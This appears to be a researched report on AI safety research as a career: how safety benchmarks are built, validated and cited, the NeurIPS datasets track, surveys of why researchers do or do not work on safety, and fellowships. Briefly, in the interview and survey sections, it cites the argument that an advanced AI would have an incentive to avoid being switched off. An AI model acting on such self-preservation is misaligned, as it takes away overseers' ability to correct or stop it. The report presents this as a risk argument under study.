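*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), one of the best-known safety benchmarks, shows what the work involves. To test whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, the researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief, in 38 categories such as health, law and finance. They then tested existing models, including GPT-3 and GPT-2. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Two of the three researchers were at Oxford and the third was at OpenAI.

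Defining the property to be measured and writing the questions take thought and reading but almost no computing power. The choice of questions affects how consistently different methods score them. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran the requests from five benchmarks of harmful requests through all five benchmarks' scoring methods. The methods disagreed most about requests that an automatic filter had selected for sounding toxic. They agreed most on requests that had specific, checkable answers or that a model could fully carry out in text.

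Next, the student has to validate the benchmark's questions and scoring. The scoring is easy to get badly wrong. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that one benchmark's scorer marked 97% of models' answers to a set of its own requests as unsafe. Another benchmark's scorer marked only 12% of the same answers as unsafe, because it required specific harmful details, while the original counted almost any answer as unsafe. A student can catch a fault like this by grading a few hundred answers by hand and comparing the results with the automatic scores.

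Running the models is also affordable. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used 13 open models, starting from four with seven to nine billion parameters, which a university can run on its own hardware. They generated each answer once and reused it for all five scorers. Providers of commercial models charge per request, so a benchmark of a few hundred short questions costs far less than one on which AI agents work for hours. A student would need outside help mainly to test unreleased models or to check questions on subjects that require an expert, such as biological weapons.

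Releasing the benchmark means publishing the data and code so that other people can use them, and many teams do this carelessly. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code from 31 safety benchmark papers. The code ran as supplied for 39% of the papers and after repairs for another 29%. The rest had code that failed or no public code. The most common faults were mismatched software versions and file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. A student can find both by installing the benchmark on a clean machine.

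Releasing a jailbreak benchmark can help attackers. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 model responses to successful jailbreaks in the public files of JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark. Of the 31 papers they reviewed, most discussed ethics in the text, but only 6% had a code repository with suitable ethical guidance.

### Do benchmark papers get more citations?

Famous benchmarks make creating a benchmark look like a better route to citations than it is. In March 2026 the website Paper Digest ranked HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests under attack, as the seventh most influential paper from ICML 2024. But HarmBench is famous partly because so many people cite it, so comparing it with an average methods paper would not show that benchmarks attract more citations. Counts for the same paper can also differ between indexes. In December 2025 the index Scinapse listed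 only 138 citations for the 2022 conference version of the TruthfulQA paper, and an index that also counts citations to the earlier preprint could give a much higher figure.

Most benchmarks get far less attention. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the most popular 22% of language datasets with first recorded results in 2018 were used in as many papers as all the others combined, which works out to about 3.5 times as many papers per dataset.

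Chu and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. They searched for every benchmark paper released between November 30, 2022 and November 1, 2024 on jailbreaks, hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) or prompt injection (an attacker hiding instructions in text that a model will read). They compared the 31 they found with 382 other papers on the same safety problems. Excluding self-citations, the benchmark papers averaged 30.6 citations and the others 47.8.

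The averages are misleading, however, because a few extremely popular papers can raise them a lot. In a random pairing of a benchmark paper with another safety paper, the benchmark paper is 13 percentage points more likely to have the higher citation count than the lower one. That difference isn't statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 7-point disadvantage to a 32-point advantage. This comparison is more relevant than the averages for a student who can't count on writing a hit, and it suggests that a benchmark does about as well as other safety papers, or slightly better.

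The comparison group came from curated lists of safety papers, so it probably left out many obscure ones. Benchmarks might look better against ordinary papers. Jailbreak benchmarks gained citations faster on average than other jailbreak papers, while hallucination benchmarks gained them more slowly than other hallucination papers. There were only 12 jailbreak benchmarks and 13 hallucination benchmarks, so one or two popular papers could account for either result.

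Among the benchmark papers, citations were strongly correlated (0.73) with the most prominent author's h-index. Papers with runnable code also had more citations than those without accessible code, but neater code made no measurable difference. These correlations may not be causal, since a prominent author may have better ideas. Students can make sure their code works, but getting a famous co-author usually depends on their choice of advisor.

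### The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets

NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Before then, according to Vanschoren and Yeung, it accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. The usual reviewing rules suited papers about algorithms better. For instance, authors often couldn't stay anonymous when their dataset was already online under their university's name.

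The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track accepted 174 of 484 submissions (36%) in its first year, as Vanschoren and Yeung reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (2021). By 2024 its acceptance rate had fallen to 25.3%, close to the main track's 25.8%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). Submissions to the track rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025.

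Papers from the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track had their own proceedings in 2021 but have appeared in the main NeurIPS proceedings since 2022. A student who publishes in the track therefore gets a NeurIPS paper, though it is unclear whether hiring committees give it as much credit as a main-track paper.

Reviewers find these papers hard to rank. The 2025 organizers noted that a dataset is seldom technically wrong in the way an algorithm can be, so scores tend to be high and close together, and much depends on whether reviewers think the dataset is useful. In a NeurIPS survey after the 2025 decisions, 11% of the 155 reviewers who replied had judged papers without opening the datasets. Some authors complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than practical value. Reviewers could underrate a benchmark for a neglected danger, because few of them will already want one.

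For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations and Datasets" and widened its scope. It now explicitly invites papers that criticize existing benchmarks, study how they become less useful over time, or report negative results, and says a submission need not "beat a baseline". A student interested in safety could therefore publish a study showing that a popular safety test is misleading without building a better one.

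The rules have also become stricter. Reviewing is now double-blind by default. NeurIPS requires authors to host new datasets somewhere that will keep them available long-term, and to submit working code if the main contribution is a tool such as a benchmark. Authors must also describe each dataset in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, warned that reviewers would see a flag on dataset submissions that left out the responsible-AI fields, which cover matters such as how the authors collected the data and what biases it has. Meeting these requirements takes time but little computing power.

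### Careers that included a benchmark

TruthfulQA's senior author, Owain Evans, was at Oxford when the paper came out. According to MATS's *Owain Evans*, Evans now runs an independent safety non-profit in Berkeley and has mentored more than 30 junior researchers. The interview podcast AXRP (2025) introduced Evans as research lead of the non-profit, Truthful AI, and mentioned TruthfulQA among earlier papers. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was another of TruthfulQA's three authors.

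The benchmark fits Evans's later career, but it was one of many projects. An archived copy of his website, *Owain Evans*, lists another 2021 paper, *Truthful AI*, about developing and governing AI that does not lie, as well as work on forecasting and on whether models can detect that they are being tested. Stephanie Lin, the benchmark's first author, was probably in the position closest to a student's. She wrote another paper with Hilton and Evans the following year.

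Dan Hendrycks's career is a second example. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving in 57 subjects. Hendrycks now directs the Center for AI Safety, where MMLU co-authors Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika also worked by 2024. All three also co-wrote HarmBench. But MMLU measures general ability rather than safety, and Longterm Wiki also credits Hendrycks with foundational work on adversarial robustness and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. MMLU may have helped Hendrycks build the center, but nothing in the public record separates its effect from that of the other work.

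Outside AI safety, *Impact, Attention, Influence* (2023) compared the five most cited and five least cited self-driving datasets whose latest release was in 2019. It argues that a successful dataset can help a career, because some dataset authors became professors. The study didn't compare them with similar researchers who made no dataset, so it can't show that the datasets got them those jobs.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

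A safety-minded student also wants to know whether a heavily cited benchmark would make AI safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models scored better on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable. If so, a company could train a bigger model and use its higher score to advertise ordinary progress as safety progress.

"Safetywashing" starts with 26 chat models and their scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU and tests of mathematics. It puts the scores on a common scale and uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varies most across the models. This combination, the capabilities score, accounts for 70.8% of the variation. The paper then ranks the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measures how closely each safety ranking matches the capabilities ranking.

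The measure they used, Spearman's correlation, is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

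| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| HarmBench, with jailbreaks written by people | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

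Scores on about half of the benchmarks were closely tied to model capability. A developer could raise a TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model, but doing so would lower a WMDP score, because the larger model would contain more knowledge of dangerous biology. To improve on WMDP, the developer has to remove or suppress that knowledge.

A benchmark's choice of metric can matter as much as its subject. Ren and colleagues compared two metrics for calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) on the same questions. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the other metric had a correlation of only 20.1%. Unlike the other metric, the Brier score, on which lower is better, adds a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) for a model that is right with probability *p*. A model that is right 50% of the time and always 50% confident therefore scores 0.25, while one that is right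 90% of the time and always 90% confident scores 0.09, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

A high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant. Models that repeat fewer falsehoods are useful whatever the cause, but if the problem shrinks as models grow, a student's effort may do more good elsewhere. The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. The sample here ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time, and a very weak model may fail a safety question because it doesn't understand it. Among models of similar ability, the correlation could be much weaker. Several of the study's researchers had also helped create HarmBench, which got a favorable result.

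The models in the study are long out of date, so its exact figures are too, but the method is still useful. A student can write 50 trial questions, run them on a couple of dozen open models and check the correlation before writing hundreds more. Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report this correlation, though they warned that a low one doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

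Later work found different weaknesses. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and called for better probabilistic measures and a clearer account of what the tests can't measure. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the scorer usually moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the requests did, although they treat this as suggestive because they tested only 13 models. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks throughout, but those in the middle moved much more, and one model adapted for finance shifted by nine places. Companies and auditors cite such scores as evidence about a model's safety, but a mid-ranked model's result could depend on which benchmark they picked.

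Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same harm agree with one another. If two benchmarks both measure willingness to help with fraud, their fraud rankings of models should match each other more closely than either matches the same benchmark's ranking for another harm. That held for only four of ten kinds of harm. The benchmarks agreed fairly well about fraud and adult content, but not about privacy, political campaigning or hate.

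Benchmarks also become less useful once they are saturated, meaning that the best models all score too close to the top to be distinguished. Authors then have less reason to use them. One language researcher told Sadeghi and colleagues about looking for gaps in what leaderboards cover, because "novel research comes from small areas they're not doing well". A student is more likely to make a useful benchmark by filling such a gap than by compiling another set of harmful requests.

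### Shared tests and who looks after them

Despite these faults, shared benchmarks are better than having none. Before they existed, jailbreak papers calculated success rates in incompatible ways, and many kept their prompts secret, so nobody could tell whether one attack was stronger than another. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* to give researchers a standard way to compare attacks and defenses. Public tests also let outsiders find faults in the tests themselves. Ren and colleagues had to run TruthfulQA to show that it tracked capability, which they could do because it was public. Critics of a purely conceptual argument about deceptive models have nothing comparable to rerun.

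This advantage lasts only while everyone runs the same test. Some benchmark code relied on OpenAI's software library without specifying a version, and stopped working when the company changed the library. Each user then had to fix the code themselves, and Chu and colleagues warn that results reported on the same benchmark may come from different code.

Somebody has to maintain a benchmark after its release, usually without pay. Vanschoren and Yeung made researchers who publish datasets at NeurIPS responsible for maintaining them, including dealing with violations of other people's rights. Researchers updated the code for safety benchmarks about twice as often as the code for other safety papers, but Chu and colleagues found no significant link between maintenance and citations. A student who publishes a benchmark in the third year of a PhD could still be answering users' questions while writing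 the thesis, and that work would add little to a CV.

Only some teams keep working on a benchmark after releasing it. Evans posted an improved multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA in January 2025, more than three years after the original. Two months later, *Expanding HarmBench* (2025), a forum post by outsiders who hoped to extend HarmBench, reported that the benchmark's creators planned no follow-up but were happy for others to build on it.

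More people might maintain benchmarks if they got better credit for it. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends giving datasets permanent identifiers so that researchers can cite the data itself as well as the paper about it. If each major version had its own identifier and list of contributors, a student who repaired an old safety benchmark could earn citations for the repair, even though the original paper doesn't list them as an author.

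## What researchers say about why they do or do not work on safety

Papers, grants and job offers give students reasons to prefer some topics over others, but researchers who stay out of safety may have different reasons, such as doubting that the danger is real. The studies that asked them most directly date from 2021 and 2022, before chat models made AI risk a common topic of conversation, so they are better evidence of what researchers thought then than of what they think now.

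### The 2022 interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoc at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. PhD students were the largest group, at 38.

Gates presented the 97 researchers with two arguments. The first was that a highly intelligent system won't do exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such a system would have an incentive to stop people from switching it off. For each argument, 55 researchers said at some point in the conversation that it was valid. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

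Gates also asked the researchers, in varying words, whether they would work on alignment themselves. Of the 55 who gave some kind of answer, 13 were potentially interested and three already did such research. Nearly all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive to work on one.

Those who weren't interested mostly said the problem wasn't theirs to solve, because they had other priorities, interests and skills or were in the wrong kind of job. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first. Others felt too far from the forefront of alignment research to be a good fit.

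Gates came to suspect that many people had understood the question more narrowly, as whether their job left them enough freedom to add an alignment project close to their existing research. A student whose pay depends on a grant for image classifiers could answer no and still think the problem is very important.

The 13 make up 24% of those who answered, but that figure overstates how common interest was. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never arrive, to avoid annoying them. If none of those without an answer were interested, the share is 13%.

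Whether researchers accepted the argument about designers' intentions had surprisingly little to do with their interest in working on alignment. Among the 50 people who gave a view on both, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who didn't. However, only about 13 of the 50 had rejected the argument, and they were probably more open-minded than the skeptics Gates didn't ask.

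The interviewees were also unusual. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied to the invitation, which offered payment and did not mention AI safety. Gates thought this favored "friendly, sociable people" who had time to spare, wanted to help or wanted the money. Such people may also be more reluctant than most to tell an interviewer that a subject bores them.

### Interest and action six months later

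At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

Oddly, when asked during the interview whether they were interested in alignment research, those 12 people had all either said no or given no answer. Of the 13 people who had expressed interest, 11 replied to the follow-up, and all reported doing nothing new.

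This may be chance. If earlier answers had no bearing on which 12 of the 82 people acted, there would still be about a 15% chance that none of the 11 interested people did. The follow-up also let people decide what counted as a new action. A vision researcher with no wish to change field could add a robustness test to a project within a week, while someone who wanted to start alignment research might still be looking for a question after six months. Some of the 13 may also have answered out of politeness.

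Saying "I'd be interested if I had a concrete problem" did not predict that a person would go and find one. A better predictor of lasting effects was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their minds about something.

Gates went on to found Arkose, a non-profit that offered calls to experienced machine learning professionals to speed up their move into safety research. Arkose spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78% said their first call had accelerated their involvement. That is far above Gates's 15%, but these professionals had agreed to talk to an organization that openly promoted safety research, and many were probably moving in that direction anyway. It is also easier to say that a call accelerated one's involvement than to name something one has done. Arkose has since announced that it is closing for lack of funding.

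### Conversations between PhD students

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) discusses publication pressure much more directly. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany, described 100 to 200 conversations, most of them with other PhD students. Many took place beside a poster titled "AI safety introduction—questions welcome" at two gatherings of European machine learning students.

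Most of the researchers listened, asked questions and accepted that there was a problem. They also knew that the academic safety community was small and that other researchers often saw it as "not serious" or "too abstract". They needed to publish, so they saw safety research as a risk to their careers. They often cared most about hearing how they could combine safety research with their careers.

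Few of the researchers Hobbhahn describes changed their work, even when they agreed that the problem was very big and that they could help. Many preferred to describe their existing topic in a way that sounded more like safety. Hobbhahn, who admitted to having done the same at some point, considered this understandable given the risks and rewards a typical PhD student faces.

Suggestions worked best when they were close to the person's research. Hobbhahn would suggest that someone in reinforcement learning work on reward design or on inferring people's goals from their behavior, and that someone studying neural networks work on interpretability. PhD students and postdocs tended to take papers seriously, even ones that had not been peer reviewed, but not blog posts.

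Among the people Hobbhahn spoke to, bachelor's and master's students were the most receptive but were years away from doing research. PhD students could follow the technical arguments but had often already committed to a subject. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, though Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful. He suggested they may have been dismissive because their status depends on their current field, which gives them a motive to think it matters more, or because they had lived through earlier waves of hype and learned to distrust big claims about AI.

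Hobbhahn kept no counts, so we can't tell from the account how many students were deterred by career risk and how many weren't interested. It does suggest that students who already accepted the argument brought up publication without much prompting. Departments have become more accepting of safety work since then, so the fear of being thought unserious has probably faded more than the need to publish.

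### People who already wanted to help

AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, surveyed people about career obstacles in early 2021. The respondents were far from typical researchers. The organizer publicized the survey as widely as possible, but estimated from the timing of replies that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

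According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, academics were much more interested than people in industry in reading lists, overviews of the field and project ideas, and much less interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and anything that would show employers their ability. Academics were also less concerned about funding. These findings come from small groups of academics, with 27 answering one question and 31 another.

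Some of the help people wanted already existed. Survey respondents' wishes included a list of resources and the chance to work with somebody more experienced, and AI Safety Support's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* replied to those it could help with. The organizer later estimated from memory that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for something that was already available. Even 20% would mean that a fair number of motivated people were held back by not knowing where to look.

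Students presumably have less need for a list of open problems now that fellowships such as MATS and Anthropic's offer projects with mentors. A student who can't get into one of those programs may still have no one to ask whether a project is any good.

### Concern without much familiarity

More recent surveys asked researchers about their beliefs, not about their choice of work. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field invited 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors but also around 100 machine learning PhD students, and got 111 replies. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% were safety researchers.

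Among all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Some respondents who agreed that researchers should be concerned must also have held one of these last two views. They may think that someone in the profession should worry, but that they don't need to do so themselves, or don't need to yet.

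Many respondents to Field's survey knew little about the ideas behind concerns about AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. The second argument Gates used is based on it. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard the term but knew nothing more. The same was true of 33% for the alignment problem.

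People who knew AI safety concepts were more worried about AI. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

Learning about AI safety may make researchers more concerned, but worried people also read more about what worries them. Including safety researchers, who are both well informed and concerned, also strengthens the link between knowledge and concern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

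Field also tested whether information changes people's minds by giving each participant one of four short texts at random. Three warned about AI or other dangerous technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Participants were slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to establish an effect, and reactions to the four texts were similar. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result is a reason for caution about Gates's finding that 51% of interviewees reported a lasting change. Gates relied on the interviewees' own judgment months later and had no comparison group.

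### What worries researchers most

The largest of these surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), seems at first to contradict Field's. In June and July 2024, the research team invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers, and it analyzed 4,260 responses. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

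A question about a person's main worry misses their other worries. A researcher who thinks AI has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, but expects it to spread lies every day, would answer "misinformation" and still agree with Field's statement that researchers should be concerned. Field cites another large survey of conference authors, in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

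The result also depends on how the researchers grouped the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and general fears about safety (1.6%) separately from existential risk. Together, the four categories come to as much as 11%, about the same as malicious use, though some answers may fall into more than one category. The different kinds of bad or careless use, combined in the same way, come to nearly 25%.

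Malicious use is also a reason to do safety research, so more than 3% of researchers may have a motive to do it. The survey suggests that far more of them would have a motive to work on jailbreaks than on a conceptual analysis of deception.

Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (about 5% compared with 1%). Those who didn't think it inevitable were much more likely to name hype.

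O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people invited, and expect that people interested in the survey's questions were more likely to reply. The survey had no question about whether respondents had considered working on safety or what had stopped them.

### Obstacles for people inside the field

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They wanted to know why the field so seldom runs studies with human participants, such as an experiment on whether a chatbot makes its users dependent on it, and they asked how careers affect this kind of research.

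Respondents rated how much each obstacle had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while the effect on publication averaged 1.0 and the effect on their career 0.93. Among the 32 technical researchers, the career average was 0.83.

Lack of time is partly a career concern, even though researchers' answers, taken at face value, suggest that careers hardly matter. One interviewee described a colleague who did large studies with people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where "you can spend a few months and get a good result". The same interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 experiment. Someone who has five years to write several papers and chooses the benchmark could honestly tick "lack of time" without thinking of the choice as a career decision.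 The social-impact researchers whom Majumdar and colleagues interviewed did connect time with careers.

Some people face severe pressure that averages don't show. One student said their advisor only wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another, a woman in a very theoretical group, avoided studies with human participants because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Bo and colleagues conclude that such pressures fall hardest on junior researchers, who depend most on the people around them.

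All 93 respondents already worked on safety or ethics, so the survey missed anyone whom career worries had kept out of the field. Recruiting mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI probably made this worse, because students who gave up on safety during their PhD would have had little reason to attend.

### The missing survey of PhD students

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked machine learning PhD students specifically why they do or don't work on safety. The closest is the *Nature* survey of PhD students in all sciences, mentioned earlier for its findings on supervision. Students could give several reasons for enrolling, and 76% of those in the US said they wanted to continue doing research, 61% were interested in their subject and 45% wanted to pursue an academic career (Nature Portfolio, 2025).

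If machine learning students are similar, a little under half start out wanting an academic career, where papers count most. That is doubtful, given how many go into industry. Students also choose topics because they like them, as the 61% figure shows. No barrier is keeping a student who enjoys computer vision and has no strong views about AI risk out of safety research.

The table compares the main reasons. Bo and colleagues' figures are averages on a scale from 0 to 4 and concern studies with human participants, not safety research as a whole.

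| Study | Disbelief | Unfamiliarity | Lack of fit | No concrete problem | Career cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support, 2021 | Skeptics unlikely to have replied | Academics wanted reading lists and overviews | Some wanted an experienced collaborator | Academics wanted project ideas | People in industry wanted jobs and ways to signal ability |
| Gates, 2022 | 40 of 95 never accepted the argument about designers' intentions | 59% had not heard of AI alignment | Common among those who said no | Common among the 13 who were interested | Some of the 13 wanted incentives |
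| Hobbhahn, 2022 | Most common among postdocs and professors | Some confused safety with fairness or self-driving cars | Current research often far from safety | People wanted options close to their own work | Fear of not publishing or not being taken seriously |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 replies | 3.4% named existential risk as main worry | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Field, 2025 | 43% thought catastrophic risks overstated | 63% barely knew of instrumental convergence | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
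| Bo and colleagues, 2026 | 1.2 for doubts about usefulness | 1.6 for uncertainty about methods | 1.3 for fit of methods | Not asked | 0.93 for career, 1.0 for publication |

### Why stated reasons can mislead

Removing the obstacle that people cite most often wouldn't necessarily make the most difference. Suppose that 60 of 100 students think safety research is important, 30 of those 60 have a concrete project in mind, and 15 of those 30 can accept the risk to their careers. Those 15 then work on safety. If each of the other 85 names the first obstacle they meet, 40 will say they don't think safety research is important, 30 that they have no project, and 15 that it would hurt their careers.

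Even so, removing the career risk would double the number working on safety, from 15 to 30. Convincing all 40 skeptics would raise it only to 25, because the other two obstacles would then stop most of them. These numbers are invented, but surveys that count reasons can easily understate the effect of an obstacle that people face only after getting past others.

People may also be wrong about their own reasons. A fourth-year student who can't change topic has a motive to decide that AI risk is exaggerated, since the alternative is to believe in a serious danger and do nothing about it. The student would sincerely report disbelief, even though it began with being unable to change topic. Someone who finds alignment dull may also mistakenly blame career incentives, because that sounds better than lack of interest.

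The person asking also affects the answer. Gates and Hobbhahn both hoped to interest people in safety, so a researcher who didn't care about it might have told them "I'd need a more specific question" to be polite. O'Donovan and colleagues, by contrast, argue that debate about AI gives too much attention to speculative future risks. An anonymous form should make people more candid, but its designers still choose the questions and categorize the replies.

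Researchers' behavior is a useful check on the reasons they give. In 2024, during the growth in safety papers that Silva and Oduro measured, very few researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Many of the new safety authors must therefore have had other motives, such as worry about misuse, curiosity about chat models, or the newly available jobs and money. Researchers who say "this isn't my field" may also be more willing to work on safety than they sound once the field becomes popular.

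### Interested people and everyone else

The studies' findings differ partly because their respondents were at different stages of involvement in AI safety. A typical conference author isn't convinced that AI could be catastrophic, or hasn't thought about it much, so responses to a general survey mostly reflect doubt and unfamiliarity. The people who filled in AI Safety Support's form had mostly passed that stage and wanted projects, mentors and jobs. Bo and colleagues' respondents had already found a way into the field, so they complained about time and money.

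A safety-minded student most resembles Gates's 13 and the people Hobbhahn met who accepted the argument but feared for their publications. Such a student can learn little about their own obstacles from figures on how many researchers doubt the danger, but the figures matter indirectly because the doubters include possible advisors, reviewers and members of hiring committees.

A survey could measure students' motives more accurately by asking them to choose between projects instead of asking for their reasons. It could offer each student a choice between a jailbreak benchmark and a conceptual analysis of deception, and randomly vary the stated chance of getting each into a top conference. If students picked the analysis much more often when its stated chance was 25% than when it was 8%, publication pressure would be influencing their choices, whether or not they mentioned it. Adding a version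 in which both projects had the same chance would show which students were already safety-minded. The choices would still be hypothetical, but students would have less opportunity to give the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

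## Fellowships meant to free students from publication pressure

Since 2018, several safety funders have paid PhD students directly. The argument is that a student who doesn't live on an advisor's grant can choose a slower or less fashionable problem. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* comes closest to stating this argument. The funder looks for people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose money comes with significant restrictions such as, for graduate students, limits on research focus and teaching requirements.

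Suppose a professor pays a student from a grant to make image classifiers robust, and the student wins a fellowship. The student can then study deception in AI models without losing pay. The professor still owes the funder results on image classifiers, but can use the freed salary to hire someone else for that work, and so has less reason to object. For a student who would otherwise have taught, the benefit of a fellowship is more time.

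Outside funding can also help a student get admitted. A professor with no spare grant money can take on a student who is already funded, and a funded student with an unusual interest may lead the professor to work on a subject that the professor would never have taken up alone.

A fellowship pays the stipend but doesn't change what happens after graduation. A student who needs several first-author papers still has better odds with short projects than with long ones. The thesis committee still has to accept the chapters, and the advisor still writes the recommendation letter and usually gives more time to students whose work the advisor finds interesting.

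If the theory is right, fellowship money should matter most to students who already want to work on a hard problem, have a willing advisor, and hope to join an employer that doesn't judge applicants by their number of papers. It should do little to change the behavior of students whose main worry is getting a professorship.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, started the first large program of this kind. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists five classes, from 2018 to 2022. The amounts listed are estimates of the cost over five years, and Open Philanthropy revised two of them. Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, preserves the original 2018 figure in its own *Open Phil AI Fellowship* and has also kept the original figure for 2021.

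| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Share selected, at most | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 180 | 7 | 3.9% | $1.135 million, later $1.245 million |
| 2019 | Over 175 | 8 | 4.6% | $2.325 million |
| 2020 | Over 380 | 10 | 2.6% | $2.3 million |
| 2021 | 397 | 5, later 4 | 1.3% | $1.3 million, later $1.0 million |
| 2022 | Not published | 11 | Unknown | $1.84 million |

The revised costs total about $8.7 million. Open Philanthropy now counts four fellows in the 2021 class but still profiles five, and it doesn't say who dropped out or why.

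Fellows received $40,000 a year for living costs, $10,000 a year for research, and their tuition and fees. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), support lasted from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD. A student selected in the third year would get no more than three years of support, and one who took the US median of 5.7 years to finish would need other funding for roughly the last eight months, while writing the thesis and looking for work. A slow project would lengthen that gap. The next call was more generous. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) offered up to five years of support, with possible renewal, and invited students who already had funding to apply.

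Open Philanthropy's fellowship accepted any research topic within AI. It gave fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which kinds of research would be most valuable and then act on their conclusions. A fellow who decided after a year that mechanistic interpretability was no longer promising could switch topics, whereas safety grants can tie researchers to the topic they started with.

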